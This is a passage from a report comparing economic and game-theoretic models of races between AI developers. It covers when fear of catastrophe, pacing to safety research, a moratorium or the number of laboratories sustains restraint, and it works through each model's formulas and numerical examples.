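A developer that fears disaster enough will be careful even without a discount to make up for the performance it gives up. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. But developers may think a disaster that could kill everyone is far worse than that, and their fear can then have the same effect as a low tax.

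The two-developer game from the start gives an idea of how much work. Suppose a disaster costs each developer C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. A reckless winner's expected payoff falls from 1 − p to 1 − p(1 + C), so the condition for "both safe" becomes

kτ ≤ p(1 + C) / (2(1 − p(1 + C))).

With a 2% chance of disaster and k = 1, the largest tolerable tax is about 1% when C is 0, 7% when C is 5 and 14% when C is 10. Once p(1 + C) reaches one half, which happens here when C is 24, neither developer would cut corners even if doing so guaranteed victory.

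This suggests that a race to build something potentially catastrophic should be fairly easy to stop. Two recent models in which rivals choose once, without seeing each other's choice, give conflicting results on whether this is true.

### Reckless for a small prize

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its version of a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but also raise the chance of crossing a critical level, unknown in advance, beyond which the technology destroys everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions alone determines the risk for everyone.

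If there is no catastrophe, the players compete with what they have built. A player of strength x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players. The exponent α is decisiveness. A player 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone.

All players choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where nobody randomises. The loosest player determines the risk, so any player with tighter restrictions can loosen them to match and gain strength without adding risk. The player who most wants to win therefore determines how much restraint is possible, because if that player has no reason to loosen restrictions further, nobody else does.

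With N players, restraint can hold only if

((N − 1)/N²) × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε.

Here π belongs to the player who values winning most. The survival elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. If loosening restrictions by 1% lowers that chance from 60% to 58.8%, ε is 2.

Polborn considers a case with two players where the risk rises in proportion to x and π = 0.1, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. Even so, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% when α is 3. When α is 30, it is 41.7% (or the maximum the technology allows, if that is lower). At 41.7%, each player's expected payoff is −0.39. If both restricted their technology almost completely, each could expect about 0.05.

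Fear of catastrophe does too little to restrain players here because each one weighs only the risk added by its own small change. At the equilibrium with α = 30, a player that loosens its restrictions by another 1% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57% and adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Making the prize less valuable doesn't help if decisiveness rises to match. With π at 0.01 and α at 300, the probability of catastrophe is still about 43%. Polborn shows that for any positive π, everyone abandons all restrictions once decisiveness is high enough.

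These figures are also the best case, because Polborn assumes that the players coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium, as they would if they moved one after another. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, since a player can't reduce the risk by being careful alone.

More players make the outcome safer. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the probability of catastrophe falls from 41.7% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten. A small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among ten players than between two, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others die. In the 2013 model with no information, extra teams increased the danger, because a team risked only the wins it would have had anyway.

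### When a moratorium holds

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states that can either pause or race. When both do the same, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures luck. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, with B = 0.15/σ. The 0.15 is the 15% risk of catastrophe that racing carries. This boost is the tax on pausing. At σ = 0.1, racing against an equally capable state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

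A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W, the winner's advantage, has the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. A moratorium is an equilibrium if neither state would break it alone, and the laggard is the more tempted of the two. Its condition is

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

The thresholds at σ = 0.1 are:

| Capability gap Δ | Frontrunner's chance if both do the same | Moratorium holds from C, at W = 1 | Moratorium holds from C, at W = 0.7 | Both racing holds up to C, at W = 1 |
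|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | 4.2 | 2.6 | Never |

A moratorium can hold even when the winner takes everything, if both states think a catastrophe is a little over four times as bad as victory is good. If W is below about 0.19, the moratorium holds at any gap, even when C is zero.

A wider gap makes the moratorium harder to sustain because a laggard that expects to lose risks few victories of its own by racing. It also makes the frontrunner less tempted to race. When the gap is 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even though the laggard races.

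More luck also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the range of thresholds at W = 1 from 1.6–4.2 to 0.8–2.5. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides the winner. Modeling a real chance that nobody succeeds would require a separate outcome with its own payoff.

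### Why the two models disagree

The models disagree even when the stakes are the same. Polborn's π = 0.1 is equivalent to C = 10 and W = 1. At those stakes, with equal capability and σ = 0.1, each state in Roussel and colleagues' model would pause whatever the other did, while Polborn's players accept a 41.7% risk when α = 30.

Higher decisiveness alone can't explain it either. As σ approaches zero, a lone racer becomes certain to beat an equally capable state that pauses, but the C needed for a moratorium rises only from 1.6 to 2.3. The required C never exceeds 5.7, whatever the gap and the amount of luck.

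The crucial assumption is how much risk a developer must take to get the boost. In the moratorium model, a state must accept at least a 15% risk of catastrophe to get ahead, while Polborn's players can get ahead by adding a fraction of a percentage point to the risk.

Changing this assumption alone reverses Polborn's result. Suppose there are still two players, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, but each can choose only between full safety and a 15% risk. Even a reckless player certain to win would have an expected payoff of 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.065, compared with 0.05 if both stayed safe. Full safety is therefore an equilibrium, however large α becomes. If the only shortcut carried a 3% risk, a player certain to win would expect 0.067 from taking it, and full safety would no longer be an equilibrium. The threshold is a risk of about 4.5%.

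The same change works in reverse on the moratorium model. If two equally capable states can choose any level of safety, they both choose full safety only when

C ≥ W/(2σ) − 1.

For a highly decisive race (σ = 0.02), this requires a C of 24. If C is 10, the states cut precautions until the risk of catastrophe reaches 56%.

| Model and values | Choice between full safety and a 15% risk | Choice of any level of risk |
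|---|---|---|
| Polborn, π = 0.1, α = 30 | Full safety is an equilibrium | 41.7% chance of catastrophe |
| Roussel and colleagues, C = 10, W = 1, σ = 0.02 | Moratorium is an equilibrium | 56% chance of catastrophe |

Decisiveness therefore matters a great deal once small shortcuts are possible. With σ at 0.1, full safety needs a C of only 4, so a C of 10 would sustain the moratorium even if states could cheat a little. In the limit where any lead wins, as in Han and colleagues' race, no finite C is enough.

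Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide. They suggest adding a third option, continued development with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. That expectation may be too optimistic for a decisive race, where small departures from full safety undo the moratorium. A laboratory can shorten one test, and a government that has agreed to pause can permit research just short of the agreed limit. States that could see and respond to such cuts, like the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, might deter them, but here each state chooses only once.

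### Preventing a race and ending one

The stakes, the boost and the cost of disaster all appear in one inequality in the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. Writing g for the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating alone, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

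g(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than g(A − B), mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Since g can't exceed one half, no boost is big enough to upset restraint once c is more than half of A − B. Abraham and colleagues also consider the countries' payoffs before anyone succeeds. If these are higher under cautious development than from accelerating alone, restraint can survive even when g(A − B) is somewhat greater than c. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds existential risk to a similar contest and likewise finds that this risk could create conditions for cooperation.

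But in Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both bear the cost, and the other can only lose ground by holding back. The same is true in Polborn's model. In the moratorium model, only the winner's precautions count, so a state that pauses against an equally capable racer still has an 18% chance of winning safely at σ = 0.1. If C is above 8.9, that chance is valuable enough for it to pause, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

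In all three models, fear of disaster can therefore keep developers in an existing pause, at least when shortcuts are risky enough. Without an agreement, it can end a race already under way only if one developer's caution reduces the danger. That seems plausible when the winner can prevent anyone else from deploying a dangerous system, but much less so when several companies release their own systems.

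Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a race in which fear of disaster makes no difference. Two states choose when to deploy a system, at an investment cost I. With probability q the system is safe and the first state to deploy gets a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. Leading is worth qV − (1 − q)D − I and following is worth −(1 − q)D. Because the disaster term is the same in both, a state prefers leading to following whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. Yet leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. With q = 0.85, I = 1 and D = 10, it runs from about 1.2 to 2.9. At V = 2, the leader expects −0.8 and the follower −1.5. The disaster term cancels only because Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Both states would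 prefer that case, which gives them 0, so the race depends on each expecting the other to deploy eventually. That expectation is reasonable if the prize is growing and will one day justify deployment despite the risk, since each state then wants to deploy just before the other.

### What a pause leaves on the table

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if everyone pauses, and that a lone builder is certain to get there first. The mutual pause is an equilibrium when the probability of disaster is at least 1/(1 + C), where C is how many times as bad disaster is as victory is good. This threshold is 10% if C is 9 and 1% if C is 99.

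Under Roussel and colleagues' pause, the race becomes safe but one state still wins, so a state that breaks the pause raises its chance of victory from 50% to at most 100%. At W = 1, a 5% risk is then enough to deter it, compared with 10% in the post. A pause followed by safe development should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban, provided that both sides believe safe development will follow.

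Enmity, or how much a developer would hate losing, doesn't affect whether the permanent ban is an equilibrium, since nobody loses while it lasts. That is an advantage over a pause that still produces a winner, where greater enmity makes cheating more attractive.

### How frightened developers are

All these results depend on a number that nobody has measured, which is how heavily decision-makers weigh a disaster against victory. Polborn opens with an unusually explicit example from 1942, when physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. If the bomb had guaranteed victory, that limit would imply a C of about 300,000.

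The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test was 2.5 times as powerful as expected because the designers had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as nearly inert. If developers have convinced themselves that the risk is close to zero, even an enormous C won't make them hold back.

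Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control of AI as a worse outcome. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, to the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year, and to the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of growing concern, but a government sacrifices very little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of how much advantage it would give up. The public may also be more worried because they think disaster is more likely, which is separate in the model from how bad it would be.

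Leaders may also value victory more than their citizens do. One reader of the LessWrong post observes that getting superintelligence soon could let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would make C smaller for the leader than for a state planning over generations.

Greater fear of disaster can even speed up a race when each side thinks it is more careful than the other. In Tan's model, a state that expects its own system to be safe with probability 85% and its rival's with probability 80% has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason gets stronger as D rises. In the earlier example, this lowers the smallest prize for which the state prefers to lead from about 1.2 to 0.6. If D doubles to 20, it prefers to lead for any prize above zero. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing at the frontier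 partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

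## Fudenberg and Koh: slowing to the pace of safety research

In Tan's model, each state races because it expects the other to deploy eventually. If developers can watch each other and change speed at any time, each can instead hold back for as long as the other does. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this option in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Firms in their model can race, stop, or pace. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety research advances. Amodei and many employees of AI companies called for pacing in the same year.

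Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and this speed is the rate at which the firm's capability grows. A safety threshold, the highest capability that researchers can make safe, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the risk per year) grows or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

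A firm that develops at speed g when it could develop at speed 1 gives up a fraction 1 − g of its speed, so the tax τ is 1 − g. Its profit depends on its own capability A and its rival's capability A′:

profit = e^(αA − βA′).

A firm progressing at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh don't specify the unit of time. If it is a decade, then in one of their main examples α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and g is 0.5, which makes the tax 50%.

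### Racing and pacing

A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions relative to each other and to the safety threshold. If the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then follow it at speed g. If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader often waits for it. The firm behind has a reason to hurry, because a longer wait would make the leader less willing to hold back.

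To compare the two strategies, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, written λ here. This is the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x, with discount rate r and hazard λ, is worth 1/(r − x + λ) in total. For two firms level at the threshold, this gives:

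- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the two firms give up by slowing down together. If λ is lower than this, pacing forever is not an equilibrium, since either firm could do better by racing even if its rival raced in response.

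A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Suppose it is slightly ahead and follows the threshold while its rival races. Its profit now grows at gα − β, compared with α − β if it raced. It has given up (1 − g)α, and it gains from even a short slowdown only if λ is greater than that. This produces a second boundary, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium:

| Effective hazard λ | In the example | Equilibria |
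|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two boundaries | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the position of the threshold.

In the example, the actual hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing, equivalent to an effective hazard of 9%. Pacing is then worth 4 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 3.45, but both are equilibria. To show why, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader at the threshold whose rival is a year of full-speed progress behind. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the rival then paces too, but only 3.40 if the rival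 keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to follow.

An agreement to pace also has to start before the firms are too far ahead of safety research. Solving the example for two level firms shows that waiting stops being worthwhile once they are about six and a half years of full-speed progress above the threshold. At that distance, safety research would need 13 years to catch up, and the hazard is already around 42% a year. A pause doesn't reduce the danger from systems the firms already have, so they do better to collect what profit they can than to wait.

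### What happens as the tax vanishes

Both boundaries are proportional to the tax, so a small tax is enough if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the threshold. If that level is 1% a year, racing stops being an equilibrium once the tax is below 5%, given the example's values of α and β.

But the hazard may start at zero and rise gradually. The effective hazard then also depends on the tax. When the tax is small, a firm gains less speed by racing, but it also takes less risk because it pulls ahead of safety research only slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain, but their formulas also show that it can eventually stop making pacing easier.

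The next table uses the example's α, β and discount rate. It shows how many percentage points the yearly risk from a gradual hazard rises for each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold.

| Tax | Fixed hazard: pacing possible from | Fixed hazard: racing possible up to | Gradual hazard: pacing possible from | Gradual hazard: racing possible up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 2.9 points | 7.5 points |
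| 10% | 1% | 2% | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 points | 4 points |

In the limit, the two boundaries for a gradual hazard are (α − β)(r − α + β) and α(r − α + β), and neither is zero. If the hazard rises by less than 2 points, pacing can't be sustained at any tax above zero, and the firms' own profits are higher if they race. If it rises by between 2 and 4 points, both firms would prefer to pace and would give up almost nothing by doing so together, but racing remains an equilibrium however small the tax is.

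The two limits differ because of β, the profit each firm takes from its rival. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but recovers part of it because its rival takes fewer of its customers. A firm that slows down alone recovers nothing. With α at 20%, suppose β rises from 10% to 19%. Racing together then increases profits by only 1% a year, so the firms lose very little by pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone loses as much as before. At a tax of 50%, the first limit falls from 5% to 0.5% and the second stays at 10%. In this model, stronger competition for customers makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, but it gives neither firm more reason to slow down first.

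A smaller tax still makes the race less dangerous. Suppose the hazard rises by 3 points for each year of progress beyond the threshold, so that racing is an equilibrium at every tax in the table. Two racing firms then have a 53% chance of disaster within ten years if the tax is 50%, and a 1.5% chance if it is 1%. If the race never ends, disaster is eventually certain in both cases, but the smaller tax gives governments and firms far longer to change course.

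In the two-developer game at the start of this report, a small enough tax always made safety competitive, because recklessness carried a fixed risk no matter how little speed it gained. Fudenberg and Koh's gradual hazard is closer to the small shortcuts in Polborn's model.

### How dangerous an equilibrium can be

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms use strategies that depend on the whole history of the race, and they consider every equilibrium in which firms carry out their threats only when doing so is in their interest. Firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, as long as the hazard's ceiling is low enough to make the threat believable. But this works only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to racing, so the first boundary stays the same.

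Below that boundary, racing from the start is the only possible outcome if firms also discount the future heavily enough. With α at 20% and β at 10%, that means a discount rate of at least 45% a year. More patient firms might manage partial restraint, though not permanent pacing.

Cooperation can also be unsafe. When the hazard is fixed and lies between the two boundaries, patient enough firms can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. In such an equilibrium, both earn more than they would by pacing, but they take risks that pacing would have avoided. A regulator that saw one firm holding back could mistake turn-taking for caution.

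For any given period, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster across all these equilibria. A firm can always guarantee itself a certain profit by racing. It can sometimes guarantee a higher one by pausing, because its rival also loses everything in a disaster and so has reason to be careful. An equilibrium with too much danger would give the firms less than this guaranteed profit, so one of them would abandon it. The argument requires a tax below 50% and a discount rate above α.

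Below the second boundary, the limit rules out nothing, because perpetual racing is itself an equilibrium and no other path is more dangerous. In the example with an effective hazard of 9%, the chance of a disaster within ten years is zero if the firms pace and 80% if they race, and the model doesn't determine which they will do.

### When rivals can't see internal systems

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies may use a new system internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. A rival learns of the system only when it is deployed, and profits and danger also depend only on deployed systems.

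A firm that secretly starts to race can now build up a lead before its rival responds. With a lag of two years and a tax of 50%, the lead is equal to a year of full-speed progress. The rival then races as well, but it never catches up, so the first firm keeps its advantage until there is a disaster. With a fixed hazard and the other values from the example, solving the model gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

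| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

With a hazard of 10% or more, a firm wouldn't want to pass the threshold even if its rival never found out. A lower tax has a similar effect. With a hazard of 7%, pacing holds however long the lag is, as long as the tax is 35% or less.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR. But an evaluator does not prevent a race when both firms expect one, since racing is an equilibrium at every lag. This is true even at a high hazard, because they use a weaker definition of equilibrium when systems are hidden. They leave out any danger from a system before its release. If an undeployed system could cause a disaster, secrecy would add to the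 risk directly as well as making pacing harder.

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, publishing capabilities could make firms less careful by showing them that they were close in capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's capability helps because a firm can respond to it.

But faster detection is not always better. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops developing can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and computing facilities would cost too much. The danger comes from development itself and ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of capability, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and, once the danger is great enough, will want to stop too.

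When news of a stop arrives late, each firm prefers its rival to stop first, so that it can continue until it is sure. If the news is slow enough, both may race until there is a disaster. If it is fast enough, they always stop eventually, but they go further than they would with immediate news.

The firms in the earlier model may also suspect that a rival will never stop. They race until disaster when trust is low and usually stop when it is high. At intermediate levels, faster detection has two opposite effects. A firm that stops first spends less time in danger from a rival that hasn't yet noticed and is still developing, but a firm also loses less by continuing until its rival has stopped. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and improving it further can restore that equilibrium. In the September model, by contrast, a shorter detection lag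 never makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that paces can speed up again if its rival cheats.

### What the model assumes about firms and safety

Pacing in the September model needs no contract, since each firm slows down out of self-interest. This matters because, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, antitrust law might prohibit competitors from agreeing to pause. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, which include that several leading laboratories in different countries stop on the same terms and verify that the others have stopped. The model supports the demand for verification. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, firms still need some way to form the expectation that others will pace, and the law may forbid them to discuss it.

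The model also has only two firms. The hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so one firm out of ten would bring back the danger if it had the means to lead and no interest in pacing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value.

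Firms in the model care only about profit, so they count a disaster only as the loss of the profits they would have earned. If they counted it as twice that loss, they would treat a given hazard as if it were twice as high. With a fixed hazard, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. The firms ignore harm to everyone else, so they may prefer to race at a level of danger the public would never accept.

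The most doubtful assumption is that safety research advances at speed g whatever the firms do. If firms had to pay for this research, each would be tempted to leave it to the other, because a higher threshold protects both. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find a similar problem with deployment, where firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. If researchers learn about safety mainly by studying new systems, pacing could also slow the threshold's rise. In the example with an effective hazard of 9%, both firms would still prefer pacing if it cut g from 0.5 to 0.2, but not if it cut g below 0.1. But firms that pace could move staff and computing power to safety research, which would raise g and lower the tax.

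The firms in the model also always know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about which systems are safe, so a firm that believes it is pacing may appear to its rival to be racing. If firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, one honest disagreement could start a permanent race. The pacing strategy based on current positions is more forgiving, because a firm that has gone too far can usually wait for safety research and its rival to catch up.

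## How many laboratories compete: two models of 2026

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms, but more than two companies are building frontier AI, and the earlier models differ on the effect of adding competitors. In the 2013 model with no information, the threshold is 1/(en), so it falls with each new team. In Polborn's static game, more players make a catastrophe less likely. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with fellow economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, more players make a catastrophe more likely.

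### When AGI is worth less than nothing

Each firm in this model splits scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

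In the model, the arrival of AGI has a positive expected payoff for each firm as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected payoff is negative, but all the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

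A small calculation with similar ingredients shows where such a number can come from. Suppose that the first firm to build AGI gets V if the system is safe and the others get nothing, while a disaster costs every firm D. The probability of disaster, d, is equal to the share of resources that the winner spent on speed. With n identical firms, AGI's arrival is worth

(1 − d)V/n − dD

to each of them. An extra firm reduces everyone's chance of the prize but not anyone's loss in a disaster, so for any given d the expected payoff falls as n grows.

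The firms choose d through their spending. A little more speed makes a firm more likely to be the winner, which is worth (1 − d)V − dD. But it also makes the firm's own system more dangerous, at a cost of d(V + D). The difference is V − 2d(V + D). In equilibrium, this equals the value of letting the race continue as it is. At the critical number that value is zero, so d = V/(2(V + D)), and putting this into the payoff above gives

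n = 2 + V/D.

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the critical number is three. The next table shows the results for that case with a discount rate of 5% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to build AGI with the small budget and one year with the large budget.

| Firms | Disaster probability, small budgets | Disaster probability, large budgets | Expected payoff from AGI, large budgets |
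|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 20.8% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.4% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 29.9% | 30.9% | −0.24 |

With five firms and large budgets, each firm's discounted payoff from racing is −0.14. A firm that left the race would expect −0.27, because the other four would continue without it. If nobody built AGI, all five would get zero.

Extra resources lower the risk with two firms and raise it with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also reports that this effect changes sign at its critical number of firms. In the calculation, this happens because larger budgets bring AGI closer. When AGI's arrival is good news, a firm has less reason to hurry and can spend a larger share of its budget on safety. When its arrival is bad news, a firm can improve its position only by winning, so it spends a larger share on speed. The sign changes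 exactly at the critical number because risk here depends on the share of its budget that a firm spends on safety. If risk depended on the amount spent, extra resources would still lower it at that number.

Making safety easier to achieve has a similar effect. Halving the probability of disaster at every division of the budget has the same effect on d as doubling every firm's resources. With large budgets, the risk falls from 20.8% to 20.4% for two firms and rises from 28.4% to 28.5% for five, because the firms convert nearly all of the improvement into speed. The risk falls in step with further research only once the firms are spending everything on speed, much as it did at the performance boundary in Modeling Cooperation's app.

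Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can be both safe and fast. This makes sense when there are fewer competitors than the critical number, but a government would have to know that number. In the calculation, it is twelve if the benefit of winning is ten times the harm of a disaster, and just over two if the harm is ten times the benefit. With five firms, giving each more computing power could therefore help or hurt, depending on a ratio that the firms themselves may disagree about.

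The economists also find that a government project designed to put safety before speed can improve the outcome, partly by making private firms more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead proposes private liability, which would change what a reckless firm stands to lose but not the number of firms.

Competition can push firms to deploy sooner, but some may instead wait to learn from a rival's deployment. Choi and colleagues model both effects and find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated, and frontier laboratories build similar systems.

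### The price of one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the alignment tax in months of delay. The race covers a takeoff period that starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, they put 50% of it into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three lose what they have at stake.

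Delay reduces danger because safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later system. In the calibration, a month of it lowers the hazard still ahead by about 8%. But delay also means spending more time with systems that are already dangerous. The net effect is what Gan calls the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. (Cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.)

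If three laboratories are level and only one delays by a month, that laboratory loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting. It also falls behind, which lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%. The winner's prize is three times as large as the stake that every laboratory keeps if there is no catastrophe, so the lower chance of winning reduces the laboratory's expected payoff by another 2.5%. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if the extra month is worth at least 2.75% of its expected payoff.

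For that price, the laboratory makes only its own development safer, which is a third of the industry's hazard. A month of delay by all three must therefore be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before any one of them will accept its own part of it. The general formula for the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate and π the prize's share of everything at stake. κ (kappa) is decisiveness, here the rate at which a month's lead raises a laboratory's odds against a rival.

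Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, nobody falls behind and the laboratories count the whole reduction in hazard, so their hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month. If laboratories chose separately but speed had no effect on who won the prize, the hurdle would be 0.75%. Discounting and the harm to rivals that each laboratory ignores therefore account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest.

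In the calibration, the value of a month is higher when research is faster, so each laboratory speeds up until that value reaches its hurdle:

| Who decides, and how | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
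| No reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A month is a small tax on an 18-month project, but the racing laboratories would turn it down even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe for all of them from 75% to a little under 73%. Each laboratory would reduce its own chance of winning by doing its part.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest's reward for speed while laboratories still ignore the harm to rivals closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If laboratories first start counting all the hazard they add, removing that reward afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The two effects multiply, because a laboratory that counts a third of the hazard acts as though every benefit of speed were three times as large. Gan reports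 the average of these two shares, 65%.

The 69 months also depend heavily on the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the model whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months a laboratory has about 2,900 times its original computing power, so 0.06% of it is more than the entire original supply. Under the common rule, laboratories in effect do very little capability research until computing power is abundant. If growth slowed, keeping to such a rule would take much longer. If the rule can add at most 12 months of delay, the best common research share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

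### Where the numbers come from

A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supplies the 18 months, the 75%, the number of laboratories and the judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause, and uses the 40% to work out how fast safety knowledge grows. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

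Gan also sets the strength of the contest, κ, by assumption rather than observation, choosing the value that makes it an equilibrium for racing laboratories to put 50% of their compute into capability research. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 8.3% is therefore the hurdle that would make full speed rational for laboratories that accept the 75% estimate. If a laboratory thinks the danger is much smaller, a weaker contest would be enough to explain its speed.

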